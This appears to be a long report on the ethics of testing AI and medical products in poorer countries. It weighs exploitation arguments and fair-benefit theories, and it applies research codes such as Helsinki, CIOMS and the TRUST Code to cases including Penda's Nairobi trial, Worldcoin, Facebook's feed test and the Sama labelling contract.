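The claim fails if the sponsor already owes something to the host population. Some host countries are poor partly because of what richer countries did to them, and a company that saves money because of that poverty arguably owes some of the savings to the people who live there. The philosopher Alex John London complained in *Justice and the Human Development Approach to International Research* (2005) that the debate over trials had avoided these larger questions of justice in favour of practical ones that seemed easier. If there is such a debt, a company that stays at home and pays nothing is not blameless. This may mean that neglect is worse than people thought, not that exploitation is better.

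Wendler and Shah (2017), in *Fair Benefits and Its Critics*, reply that rich countries' general duties to the poor are owed to all poor people, not only those who live near a trial. A sponsor that gives its drug away in the two countries that tested it does nothing for poor people elsewhere. It could meet its general duties by giving to charities, and then judge each trial by whether its own terms are fair. This is a good answer to the question of whom the sponsor should help, but it does not show that a company does nothing wrong if it neither runs trials nor gives to charity.

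Malmqvist's own argument is that a sponsor that exploits people by taking advantage of unjust conditions also becomes complicit in the injustice, even if it owed them nothing beforehand. A company that stays at home does not, so exploitation can be worse than neglect even when it leaves people better off.

But profiting from an injustice is not always wrong. In an example from the philosopher Matt Zwolinski, an arsonist burns down a house and a builder charges the owner the normal price to rebuild it. The builder profits from a crime but wrongs nobody. Malmqvist can accept this, because his argument is about deals that are already exploitative. Complicity may therefore explain why an unfair deal in Malawi is worse than the same deal in Norway, but it cannot show which deals are unfair.

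### Who else pays, and what did people know?

A trial can also harm people who never joined it. Bioethics Today's *The Potential for Infrastructure Benefits and the Responsiveness Requirement* reports that essentially no data show that hosting trials improves local care, and that trials can divert staff and money from treatment to research. Suppose the $40,000 of staff time in the invented deal came from the nurse's weekly visits to a village. People there would lose their eye checks without being asked.

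The non-worseness claim covers only deals that harm no outsiders, so it applies to fewer real tests than it seems to. Software tests often affect people who never agreed to take part, such as the friends of those who took Aleksandr Kogan's Facebook quiz.

The four patients who were wrongly given the all-clear had agreed to a gamble that was in their favour. Ethics committees accept such gambles because almost no trial could run without them. But the company could also have let the nurse check everyone, which would have cost little and caught the four mistakes. Participants can reasonably accept a risk and still object that the company had no good reason to impose it.

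Defenders also concede that their claim does not apply to people who did not understand what they were agreeing to. Patients who understand but have no good alternative are a harder case. Some people join trials because that is how they can see a doctor, and Camporesi's *Trading participation for access to health-care* treats this trade as morally relevant in itself. Having no good alternative does not make consent invalid; if it did, nobody could consent to an urgent operation.

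People can also know enough to turn down a harmful deal but not know that a better one was available. The hospital's director can see that $60,000 is better than nothing, but may not know that the company would have paid a hospital in Texas $400,000. If companies had to publish what they pay each site, directors could use those figures to bargain, and no one would need to forbid the trial.

### Better than nothing, and still wrong

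A test may be wrong even if the participants agree to it and gain from it. In 2017 the philosopher Joe Horton described a case in which a building is about to collapse on two children. A passer-by can save one or both of them, but either way the rubble will crush his arms. He may walk away, because the injury is so severe, or he may save both. But it would be wrong to save only one, even though that is better for that child than walking away, because he could save the other without further injury.

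*Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim* (2022) similarly concludes that a factory owner need not hire anyone but owes a non-exploitative wage to anyone they do hire. A company that is coming to the hospital anyway could likewise pay $250,000 and still gain $750,000. The comparison is imperfect because the passer-by gives up nothing extra for the second child, while the company has to give up something to offer fair terms. The comparison is therefore more convincing against a company with a large profit than against a charity that can barely afford the trial.

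An ethics committee, unlike the company, has to consider what the company will do if the committee refuses. Suppose ten companies each offer a hospital the deal above, and the health ministry sets a minimum payment of $250,000. Each hospital that still hosts a test gains $210,000 instead of $60,000. The hospitals as a group therefore come out ahead if at least three companies stay, but the patients may not. For each company that leaves, patients get 30 fewer diagnoses and suffer four fewer mistakes, and they get nothing from the higher payments unless the hospitals spend the money on them.

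Without a minimum, companies can play hospitals off against each other. London and Kevin Zollman warned in 2010 that sponsors could offer the same trial to several communities and choose the one that asked for least. Each community would accept willingly, since a little is better than nothing, but together they would reduce what all of them receive. A single hospital can't prevent this by refusing, because another will accept. *Fair benefits in international medical research* (Arras, 2004) made a related objection to treating exploitation purely as a matter of individual deals. *Exploitation and Unjust Structures* (2025) criticises applied philosophers for ignoring the social structures around a deal.

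### Three views of what a fair trial requires

In 2001 the bioethics department of the US National Institutes of Health held a workshop in Malawi, which led Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues to propose a standard they called fair benefits. The existing standard, reasonable availability, required sponsors to make a successful product available to the host population. *Moral Standards for Research in Developing Countries* (2004) argued that this was sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. It is too lenient when a trial doesn't produce a successful product, because the host population then gets nothing for the risks it took. Wendler and Shah estimate that this may be the case for most trials.

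The Havrix trial is a case where requiring researchers to provide the tested product to the host country may be too strict. In the early 1990s, US Army researchers and the drug company SmithKline Beecham tested Havrix, a hepatitis A vaccine, on about 40,000 Thai children. Thailand was unlikely to buy much of the vaccine. But the children also got a vaccine against hepatitis B, a more serious problem there, and the trial improved local health services. In *The Fair Benefits Approach Revisited*, Reidar Lie, whose talk at the Malawi workshop started the fair benefits approach, wrote that he still thinks research can serve a host country in ways other than giving it a product.

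As Wendler and Shah describe it, the fair benefits framework has four conditions. The trial must address local health needs. The host's benefits must increase with the risk it bears and with how much others gain from its contribution. Local people must help decide what the benefits are. A body such as the WHO should keep a public record of past deals, so a community can compare its offer with them.

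Critics take the framework to mean that any deal a community accepts is fair. Wendler and Shah answer that a community judges a deal's fairness as a jury judges guilt, so it can be wrong. They acknowledge that the framework does not say how much benefit is enough. The public record of deals would help with that only if those deals were fair, because a record full of bad deals would make another one look normal.

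On the responsiveness view, a trial belongs in a country only if it addresses a health need there. This requirement stops sponsors from choosing a place simply because its people are poor. Supporters often combine this view with reasonable availability.

London's human development approach is the most demanding. He sees medical research as part of the system a society uses to meet its people's basic needs, so a trial should leave the host's health system better able to meet those needs. If the system could not use the results, the sponsor should help it do so or run the trial somewhere with the same health problem and a system that can use them.

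To compare the three, suppose that diabetic eye disease is common around the invented hospital, the nearest laser treatment is 300 kilometres away, and the company does not plan to sell its software in the country.

| View | Verdict on the deal | What would put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Fair benefits | Probably unfair: the hospital gets about 6% of the joint gain, and its patients take all the medical risk | A larger payment, in whatever form the hospital chooses |
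| Responsiveness with reasonable availability | Addresses a local need, but local people will not get the product | Supplying the software there if it works |
| Human development | Unacceptable: most of the 30 people with a new diagnosis cannot get treatment | Helping to provide treatment, or testing where it exists |

A payment of $250,000 towards a new maternity ward might satisfy Emanuel and colleagues, and a free copy of the software would meet the reasonable availability standard, but neither would help the 30 patients going blind. London's approach identifies what is most wrong with the deal, but a company asked to build an eye service may well test elsewhere. Then even the patients who could have afforded to travel for laser treatment would go undiagnosed.

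The fair benefits view also has an internal tension. Wendler and Shah see no reason why hosts must receive benefits related to the trial, and point out that nobody expects a shoe factory to pay its workers in shoes. But if the hospital may take its benefit in any form, it is not obvious why it shouldn't be allowed to host a test for a locally rare disease, as long as the pay is good. They answer that sponsors need a reason other than poverty for choosing a site. That requirement concerns how companies choose sites and has little to do with whether the hospital gets a fair return.

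### Vulnerability as a label and in layers

Research rules have traditionally given extra protection to everyone in certain listed groups. This approach is simple to apply but often misjudges who needs protection. A list that includes all Kenyans on low incomes covers a nurse who understands a trial better than the person recruiting her, while such lists leave out a rich man who has just learned that he has cancer.

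The Argentine philosopher Florencia Luna proposed in 2009 that vulnerability comes in layers, which depend on a person's situation and can change. A woman visiting a clinic may be ill, unable to read English, short of money and dependent on the only clinic nearby. Each is a layer of vulnerability and needs a different response. Luna later suggested dealing first with the layers that cause others. For example, if the woman cannot read the consent form, she may also give away her data and never find out that she can complain.

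Researchers can add or remove layers of vulnerability. Explaining the study aloud in Swahili removes one. Telling patients that the clinic will treat them whether or not they agree to take part removes most of another, if they believe it. A company that pays recruiters for each signature adds a layer, because people then rely for information on someone who is paid only if they agree.

### Coercion, undue inducement and exploitation

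Critics often use these three words interchangeably, but they describe different wrongs with different remedies. Coercion involves a threat to leave someone worse off than they are entitled to be. A clinic coerces a patient if it threatens to stop her ordinary treatment unless she joins a trial. Offering her $50 to join is not coercion, however much she needs the money, as long as the clinic treats her as usual if she refuses.

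Undue inducement means an offer so attractive that people stop weighing the risks properly, while exploitation usually means an offer that gives them too little. Guarding against undue inducement can therefore make exploitation worse. If an ethics committee cuts a payment from $50 to $5 to avoid tempting poor people, everyone who still accepts gets a worse deal.

In an experiment reported in 2021, Scott Halpern and colleagues tested whether money clouds people's judgment by offering American patients different sums to join real trials. In a trial on giving up smoking, about 22% agreed to join for no payment and 47% for $500, but the researchers found no sign that larger sums made people less sensitive to risk. These patients lived in a rich country and had a clear account of the risks, and committees had already ruled out unreasonable ones. The result suggests that payment does little harm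 under those conditions, but it is weak evidence about people who were never told the risks.

### The pattern and the single deal

Writers on colonialism object to judging deals one at a time. Mohamed and colleagues place software testing in a history that includes the British Empire trying out new medical practices in its colonies and American doctors experimenting on enslaved Black women in the early days of gynaecology. They also ask why Cambridge Analytica's conduct drew international attention only once it affected Western democracies. On this view, the important fact about the eye software is that a company in a rich country chose the question, wrote the contract and will own the product, as has happened many times before, and a better payment would not change that.

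Ewuoso (2023), in *Decolonial health literature can increase our thinking about ethics dumping*, argues that the harm lies in failing to engage Africans as people with their own knowledge and judgment. He adds that inclusion can itself exclude people, as when a project lists African partners but ignores what they say. Critics of a particular trial can therefore check, for example, who chose the disease, whether the local investigators could change the protocol, and who can use the data afterwards.

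The argument about patterns covers a problem that the non-worseness claim misses. A hundred trials could each be fair to their participants and still all concern questions that matter to companies in Boston, while diseases common in Malawi go unstudied. The argument is less useful to a hospital director deciding whether to sign one contract, because refusing a good deal on account of earlier bad ones would help no one. Ewuoso himself warns that some decolonial writing encourages Africans to think of themselves as victims, and cites the Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, who argues that applying decolonisation indiscriminately harms African empowerment.

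### The charge of paternalism

Some defenders of tests abroad argue that forbidding them can itself be colonial. They say that if adults in Kenya understand a test and want to join it, a committee in Geneva or London that forbids it is treating those adults like children. The Ugandan research committee chair who objected to outsiders' treatment of the AZT trials made a similar complaint.

This objection is strong against outsiders who overrule a competent local decision, but weaker against rules about what sponsors must offer. A minimum wage limits the choices of workers as well as employers, but its defenders usually argue that a worker bargaining alone cannot get the better terms the employer could afford, and rarely that workers are too foolish to bargain. The rules do not always come from outside, either. Guinea-Bissau's own government, for example, stopped the hepatitis B trial.

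Defenders also worry about the harm that protection can do. The philosopher Allen Wood warned that preventing exploitation can mean "consigning the vulnerable person to an even worse fate". In medical AI, that may mean using a tool on patients that no one has tested on people like them, which is a real prospect in Africa, where trials are rare. Under the 2024 Declaration of Helsinki, researchers must weigh the harm of excluding vulnerable groups from research against the harm of including them.

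How much this should count depends on how likely a protection is to drive companies away. Requiring a company to build an eye service may do so, but requiring it to explain the test in a language patients understand will drive away very few, and it protects patients' choices instead of overriding them. Wood also points out that governments can reduce the vulnerability itself. A hospital with a secure budget, for example, can turn down a bad offer even if no rule forbids accepting it.

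### The Nairobi trial and Worldcoin

The randomised trial of AI Consult at Penda's clinics does well on most of these criteria. Patients were asked for written consent, and 3% declined, which suggests they were free to refuse. Mistakes in primary care are a local problem, Kenyan researchers led the work, and Penda built the tool and could keep it. London would probably want to know whether Kenya's public clinics could ever use it, since Penda is a private network.

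The non-worseness claim does not fit this trial very well. Without the trial, Penda would probably have given AI Consult to every clinician when its rollout study ended, so it may be fairer to compare the control patients with patients whose clinicians had the tool. By the trial's estimate, the 4,654 control patients had between 60 more and five fewer treatment failures than they would have had with the tool. The better defence is equipoise, because nobody yet knew whether the tool helped patients.

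Participants in Worldcoin's field test received a voucher, while most of Penda's patients got no measurable benefit from its test. Worldcoin's test would be easier to defend if only gains mattered. But the non-worseness claim covers only people who understood what they were agreeing to, and the participants whom reporters interviewed had not clearly heard that it was a test.

The amount paid is a weaker objection than it may seem. The $20 voucher was for a currency that did not exist yet, but it would buy more in Indonesia than in Norway, so the company does not seem to have chosen poor countries to pay less per scan. But the scans met no local health or identity need that anyone in the villages had raised, so the test would do badly on London's approach. His theory is about medical research, though, and a company selling proof of identity could fairly say that it does not apply.

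If Worldcoin had copied Penda's procedure, trained staff would have explained the scan in the local language before anyone signed, no one would have earned a commission for each signature, and participants would have received $50 in cash. Some Kenyans would still have objected to a foreign company holding their iris data, while others would have thought $50 a good price. The participants' poverty alone would not then have justified a ban.

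## Which ethical frameworks have been proposed, and what would they change?

When Worldcoin's recruiters scanned people's eyes in Gunungguruh, an international code already required researchers to explain a study honestly and in plain local language, even to people who cannot read. The company had not adopted that code. Most research ethics frameworks have the same weakness. Their requirements are roughly right, but they work only where a committee, funder, journal or government can withhold something from those who ignore them.

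### The medical codes

The World Medical Association, which writes the Declaration of Helsinki, cannot punish anyone for breaking it. The Declaration has influence because ethics committees apply it, some national laws refer to it, and medical journals are supposed to reject studies that break it.

Earlier versions of the Declaration of Helsinki mainly addressed doctors, but under the 2024 revision everyone involved in medical research should uphold its principles. That would include a software company that supplies a clinic with a model. WMA's *Revised Declaration of Helsinki adopted by the global medical community* (2024) also lists a considered distribution of benefits, risks and burdens among the revision's themes.

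The Declaration does not mention AI, but its article on data matters to anyone who trains a medical model. Researchers need consent to collect, store or reuse data that identifies people or could re-identify them. For stored data, an ethics committee can waive consent. In the example of the Munich company that buys coded chest X-rays from a hospital in Accra, European privacy law may not cover the company's copy, because the company cannot identify the patients. The Declaration probably would cover it, because the hospital has the key that links the codes to patients. If so, an ethics committee would have to review the project.

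The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which WHO and UNESCO founded in 1949, publishes more detailed rules. According to *Revised CIOMS International Ethical Guidelines* (2016), the council widened their scope from "biomedical" to "health-related" research because the old term left out research on health data. CIOMS's *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-Related Research Involving Humans* (2016) contains three rules that bear on AI work abroad:

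- committees in both the sponsor's and the host country should review a study with a foreign sponsor, and the ethical standards should be no lower than in the sponsor's country;
- research in a poor community should respond to that community's health needs;
- researchers who collect health data from public websites should at least get the site owner's permission and post a notice of what they are doing.

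The first rule comes close to banning ethics dumping. But like the Declaration, the guidelines bind researchers only if a committee, institution or national law adopts them.

Some bioethicists think the medical rules already cover AI tools well enough. Fogarty International Center's *The Ethical Use of AI Tools in Global Health Research* (2026), from the US National Institutes of Health, starts from seven requirements that Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues drew up in 2000, including scientific validity, fair selection of participants and independent review. They later added partnership with local people for research in developing countries. Rosamond Rhodes, a bioethicist in New York, points out that a model trained on patients in rich countries may be inaccurate for people with different medical histories. A study that used it could then fail the existing requirements on validity and on the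 balance of risk and benefit, without any special rule for AI. Her colleague Henry Silverman says that AI is "not inventing new issues, it's reinventing old ones". That seems right for tests on patients, but it is less convincing for a company that tests a news feed, which the old rules never covered.

### The TRUST Code

The European Union funded the TRUST project (2015–2018) to write a code specifically against ethics dumping. Doris Schroeder, whose collection of cases helped to define the term, led the drafting. The code was first called the Global Code of Conduct for Research in Resource-Poor Settings (TRUST, 2018) and is now called the TRUST Code. It covers every discipline, so it also applies to studies that are not medical. Its 23 short articles are grouped under four values: fairness, respect, care and honesty.

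Several articles TRUST drafted with medicine or fieldwork in mind fit AI work well:

- Article 1: researchers should work out with local partners whether a study is relevant there.
- Article 10: an ethics committee in the host country should approve the study, wherever one exists, even if a committee at home already has.
- Article 13: participants must have a real way to complain, agreed with local partners at the outset.
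- Article 14: research that a rich country would prohibit or severely restrict should not take place in a poorer one. Exceptions need local agreement and a published justification.
- Article 23: weak local data protection is never an excuse for risking people's privacy.

Article 14 turns the definition of ethics dumping into a rule. It applies to studies that a rich country would not allow at all, such as a placebo trial where a cheap treatment exists. Studies that would be legal there if run properly, such as iris scanning, fall under the articles on consent and privacy instead. The article on benefit sharing covers biological material and associated information, such as gene sequences, but does not mention clinic records or photographs of faces.

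The code gets most of its force from the European Commission, which adopted it in August 2018. Applicants for EU research money who plan to work in poorer countries must explain how they will follow it. Ethics reviewers check the answers and can ask for changes to the study. *How to complete ethics self assessment* (2026), a guide from Eureka, a European network that funds research by companies and their partners, tells applicants that their answers become part of the grant agreement and may be contractually binding.

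The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) also bars EU funding for any activity abroad that all member states prohibit, even if the host country allows it. The AI Act bans systems that infer students' emotions in schools, so EU research money probably could not pay for a test of one in Kenyan schools, although the Act's exemption for scientific research leaves some room for argument. But the threshold is low, because the EU could still fund a project in Kenya if 26 member states banned the practice and one permitted it.

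The European Commission applies a different test when a project brings personal data into the EU. It can ask applicants to confirm that they complied with the law of the country where the data was collected. A rule that refuses products built on illegally collected data would extend this condition from grant applications to products on the market. On its own, the condition requires only the protection that the host country's law offers, and Article 23 was meant to prevent reliance on that law alone. European privacy law adds some of the missing protection when the applicant is based in the EU.

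### Has the code changed what researchers do?

There is good evidence that institutions have adopted the code, but very little about what happened afterward. The fullest account is REF's *Preventing Ethics Dumping with a Global Code of Conduct* (2021), a case study from Britain's national assessment of university research. It reports that researchers in at least 44 countries were aligning their studies with the code. The European & Developing Countries Clinical Trials Partnership, which funds trials in sub-Saharan Africa, had applied it to projects worth about €350 million by July 2020. The Commission's own share up to March 2020 was at least €44 million, less than a thousandth of Horizon 2020's budget of nearly €80 billion, though the rule was introduced late in that programme.

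Schroeder's own university submitted the case study to an exercise that rewards universities for showing that their research had an impact, so the university had good reason to present the work positively. The case study explains that reviewers can require changes to a project but gives no figure for how often they did. The Commission could compare its ethics reviews from before and after August 2018 to see how often reviewers demanded changes to projects in poorer countries, and whether applicants made them.

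Journals are the other route for addressing helicopter research, in which researchers fly in, collect data and publish it with little or no local involvement. Science Editor's *Addressing Helicopter Research* (2023) describes how a team from New York arrived at a teaching hospital in Ghana in 2010 without a proposal or ethics approval. The researchers gave patients with HIV a questionnaire of more than 200 questions that took four to five hours. They went home within two weeks and then offered co-authorship to the head of the unit, Margaret Lartey, who declined.

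Journals in the Nature group now give authors ten optional prompts drawn from the code, including whether a local committee approved the study and who owns the data. *PLOS ONE* wrote its own policy after it published a clinical trial with no local authors and found that its rules gave it no grounds to retract the paper. By 2023 the policy had applied to 2% of submissions. George Vousden, one of the journal's editors, acknowledged that by the time a paper reaches a journal, it is too late to involve the community.

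Helicopter research has continued. In 2023, half of the respondents to a survey of *Annals of African Surgery* readers said they had encountered it, and Nguah and Lartey (2024), in *Helicopter research*, called it a persistent drawback to fair collaboration. Monash Lens' *The biodiversity bias* (2025) reports on 3,731 papers by international teams, in which South Africa supplied twice as many authors as all of Africa's low-income countries combined. This evidence suggests that the code has not yet changed the general pattern, but it doesn't show that the code failed, since things might have been worse without it and the biodiversity papers were not a test of it.

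### Guidance written for AI

WHO published its first guidance on AI for health in 2021, with six principles that include protecting people's autonomy and making sure someone is accountable when a tool goes wrong. Shaw and colleagues note that its recommendations extend to benefit sharing and the private sector, and that WHO admitted much work remained to bring poorer countries into the discussion. In January 2024 WHO added guidance on large multimodal models (models such as GPT-4o that can handle text, images and sound), with more than 40 recommendations for governments, companies and health services. One is that governments should require independent audits after a model's large-scale release, with results published for different groups of users.

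An audit of that kind could show whether a tool works worse for Kenyans than for Americans, if the auditors analyze results for Kenyans separately. But WHO's guidance is advice, so a company can ignore it until a health ministry puts it into law or a contract.

The Indian Council of Medical Research's *Ethical Guidelines for Application of Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Research and Healthcare* (2023) addresses developers, sponsors and funders as well as doctors and ethics committees. According to the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva's *ICMR Releases Ethical Guidelines for AI in Healthcare and Biomedical research* (2023), the consent process must leave patients free to reject the AI, which goes further than most international guidance. The guidelines are not a statute, but they have more institutional backing than WHO's, because Indian institutions that do health research must have an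 ethics committee, and health research with foreign partners or funding normally needs approval from a government screening committee. An American company that wanted to test a clinical chatbot in Indian hospitals would need approval from both committees if the test were treated as research.

African governments have moved more slowly on AI specifically. In July 2024 the African Union endorsed a Continental AI Strategy, which urges member states to write AI laws, protect their citizens' data and build their own data sets and computing capacity. It creates no duties for companies. Some existing national laws are stricter. Kenya, for example, requires researchers to get a licence from its national science commission, and not just for health research. The advantage of a licence over a code is that researchers have to apply before they start.

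### Checks at AI conferences

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the large ones now ask about ethics. NeurIPS, one of the biggest, first asked authors to describe the wider impact of their work in 2020, and has required them to fill in a checklist since 2021. Authors who used crowdworkers or studied people have to report what instructions they gave, what they paid, what the risks were and whether an ethics committee approved the study. A reviewer who sees a problem can refer the paper to specialist ethics reviewers, and the organisers can reject it.

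The conference's rules on pay are inconsistent for cross-border work. Its code of ethics requires at least the minimum rate in the region where people do the work, but the notes to the checklist give the standard as the minimum wage in the data collector's country. If an American company hires labellers in Nairobi, the minimum under the code is about $1.52 an hour, the legal minimum for a receptionist there at the time of the Sama contract. Under the notes, it is the US federal minimum of $7.25, nearly five times as much, if the American company counts as the collector. The company could argue, however, that the collector was Sama's Kenyan office.

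A conference can check only what authors submit, and by then the labellers have done the work. Its checklist does not cover data sets that companies never write papers about.

### The frameworks applied to five cases

Some of the tests in the table below took place before the frameworks existed, so the table treats each framework as if it had already been in force in its present form. India's guidelines are left out because none of the five cases happened in India.

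| Case | Helsinki and CIOMS | TRUST Code | WHO guidance | NeurIPS checks | Who could have enforced them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Nairobi study (AI Consult rollout) | Apply: American review as well as Kenyan; consent to the tool or a justified waiver | Applies: feedback to patients and a way to complain | Applies: openness about the tool | Only if submitted: approval and risks | The Kenyan ethics committee |
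| Facebook feed test | Do not apply: not health research | Applies if the test is research: local partners, local relevance | Does not apply | Only if submitted: approval and risks | Nobody |
| Worldcoin | Do not apply: not health research | Applies if the test is research: explanation in local languages, host-country review, privacy | Does not apply | Only if submitted: approval and consent | Nobody; the Kenyan court used data protection law |
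| Salta system | Perhaps CIOMS, as pregnancy is a health matter: consent from families and girls | Applies if the project is research: protection against stigma | Arguably applies: assessment of its impact | Only if submitted: approval and risks | Only the province, which was running the system |
| Sama contract | Do not apply: labellers were not participants | Partly applies: fair pay and a plan for risks to staff | Does not apply: not a health tool | Only if submitted: minimum wage | Only OpenAI, through the contract |

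The frameworks agree most on the Nairobi study and would have been easiest to enforce there, though that study arguably needed them least. The committee could have asked OpenAI for proof of American approval before agreeing to the rollout. A right to refuse the AI, as in India, would have changed the study more, because patients had no way to ask for care without it.

The most useful clause for the labellers is Article 19, which TRUST probably wrote for scientists in dangerous places. Under it, the research team, local partners and employers should agree in advance on a plan for managing any risks to researchers' health or safety. Kaushik and colleagues argue that labellers are best seen as an addition to the research team. If so, Article 19 covers labellers who read descriptions of child abuse, and OpenAI and Sama should have agreed on counselling and limits on exposure before the work began.

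Applied to Salta, the frameworks raise the question of whether the province should have used AI at all, which better software could not answer. Shaw and colleagues report that participants at the 2022 Cape Town forum discussed this question about some projects, including a system meant to improve handwashing in an Indian hospital, which led people to game the algorithm. A committee that asked it about Salta might well have concluded that the province did not need a list of girls. Participants agreed, though, that some committees have more power than others to raise the question.

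Article 14 of the TRUST code would not have stopped Facebook from running its test in Cambodia, because the company could legally have run the same test in the United States. The code might still have required Facebook to find out whether the experiment would be useful to people in Cambodia. But TRUST wrote the code for research partnerships, and Facebook had no partner there.

### Do the codes export Western norms?

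Most of these documents came from European and American institutions, and critics worry that rich countries are exporting their ethics to the countries where they run experiments. Ewuoso, a philosopher in Johannesburg, argues that research in Africa should be based mainly on the values and knowledge dominant there.

The practical disagreement is often about consent, which the Western tradition treats as an individual decision. One project described at the Cape Town forum planned to record people's tribe, clan or religion in South Africa, Nigeria, Tanzania, Uganda and the United States, so that its algorithm would not be biased against any group. Some members of a community might want to appear in the data and others might not. Individual consent does not resolve this disagreement, because a conclusion about a clan also affects members who did not consent.

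Eight of the TRUST Code's 56 authors came from the South African San Institute, which represents an indigenous people with long experience of unwelcome researchers. Another eight came from a Nairobi organisation that works with sex workers, and four from a forum of Indian ethics committees. According to Schroeder, San representatives and sex workers from Nairobi contributed at every stage. Their influence shows in the text. Article 9 provides for community as well as individual agreement where local custom requires it, and Article 8 rules out any mission to impose different values. Under the Code, a study should not take place if researchers and local people cannot agree on an acceptable way to do it.

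That reply does not entirely remove the problem. The European Commission chose the topic and funded the project, and a British university led it. Ewuoso thinks inclusion on such terms can be superficial. Article 14 is also in tension with Article 8, since it makes a rich country's prohibitions the starting point for a study in Malawi. If Germany bans a kind of genetic research because of its history, Malawians may see no reason to follow. The code allows an exception if local people agree and the researchers publish their reasons. This is sensible, but only those who depart from the rich country's rule have to explain themselves.

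The objection also matters less in this report's cases than in theory. Nobody has defended the use of an English-only consent form in Indonesia as local custom, and a Kenyan judge applied Kenyan law when she found the consent Worldcoin obtained invalid. Most of the complaints came from people in the host countries, who wanted the protection that companies were already supposed to give people in their home countries.

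### Do vague codes shift the burden?

Bélisle-Pipon and Victor argue that guidelines can themselves be a form of ethics dumping, because broad principles are easy to write but leave someone else to work out what they mean. They cite the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, under which "designers, developers, and deployers" should tell people when an automated system is in use. It does not specify which of the three should do so in a given case.

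The same difficulty would arise in Nairobi, where OpenAI, Penda and Penda's records supplier all contributed to the tool. If a code requires only that patients be informed, each could reasonably assume that another was informing them. Many of the TRUST Code's articles have this gap. Under the code, a complaints procedure must be offered and local ethics review should be sought, but the text does not always specify who is responsible.

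In practice, much of the work may fall to the host country's ethics committee, which has to judge local relevance, data protection and bias in an algorithm it cannot inspect. Schroeder and colleagues note that such committees are often short of staff and money. The Declaration of Helsinki requires committees to have sufficient resources but does not specify who should pay for them.

Bélisle-Pipon and Victor object to generality, but a code for every country and discipline has to be general. They also criticise detailed checklists and uniform rules for overriding local values, so it is hard to write a code that would satisfy them.

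Rules could specify who is responsible but leave the method open. For example, the organisation that pays for a test could be responsible for ensuring that patients hear about it in a language they understand, while the clinic chooses between a poster, a conversation and a form. The sponsor could also pay the host committee a fee that does not depend on the outcome. Both changes would move work back towards the party with the most money, which is what Bélisle-Pipon and Victor mainly want.

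### Tests that no framework reaches

All of these frameworks rely on ethics committees that can refuse approval, funders that can withhold grants, or journals and conferences that can reject papers. A company avoids all of them if it pays for its own test, does not publish the results and makes no claim about health. Facebook's feed test and Worldcoin's scanning fit that description closely, as does most of Sama's work for OpenAI.

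Shaw and colleagues would count all AI development as research, including work inside companies. This wider definition would not help much by itself, because the TRUST Code already covers every discipline and still did not constrain Worldcoin. Countries where companies run tests also need a body outside those companies with the power to examine each test before it begins.

The EU has begun to create such a power at home for high-risk AI. Host countries could do something similar with powers they already have. A government can refuse a licence for equipment, as Kenya could have done with the Orb, or write conditions into a contract for software, as Salta could have done with Microsoft. It could also require companies to notify a regulator of any test that will affect more than a set number of people, whatever they call it. However, Cheryl Macpherson, a bioethicist quoted in the Fogarty International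 Center's article, describes "a real unwillingness to regulate" around the world.

Voluntary adoption has not filled the gap either. The list of organisations that had adopted the TRUST Code by December 2025 includes funders, universities and publishers, but none of the large AI companies. Drug companies such as Roche, Novartis and Sanofi did advise TRUST while it was drafting the code. They have a practical reason to care, since they must show medicines regulators that their trials were ethical.
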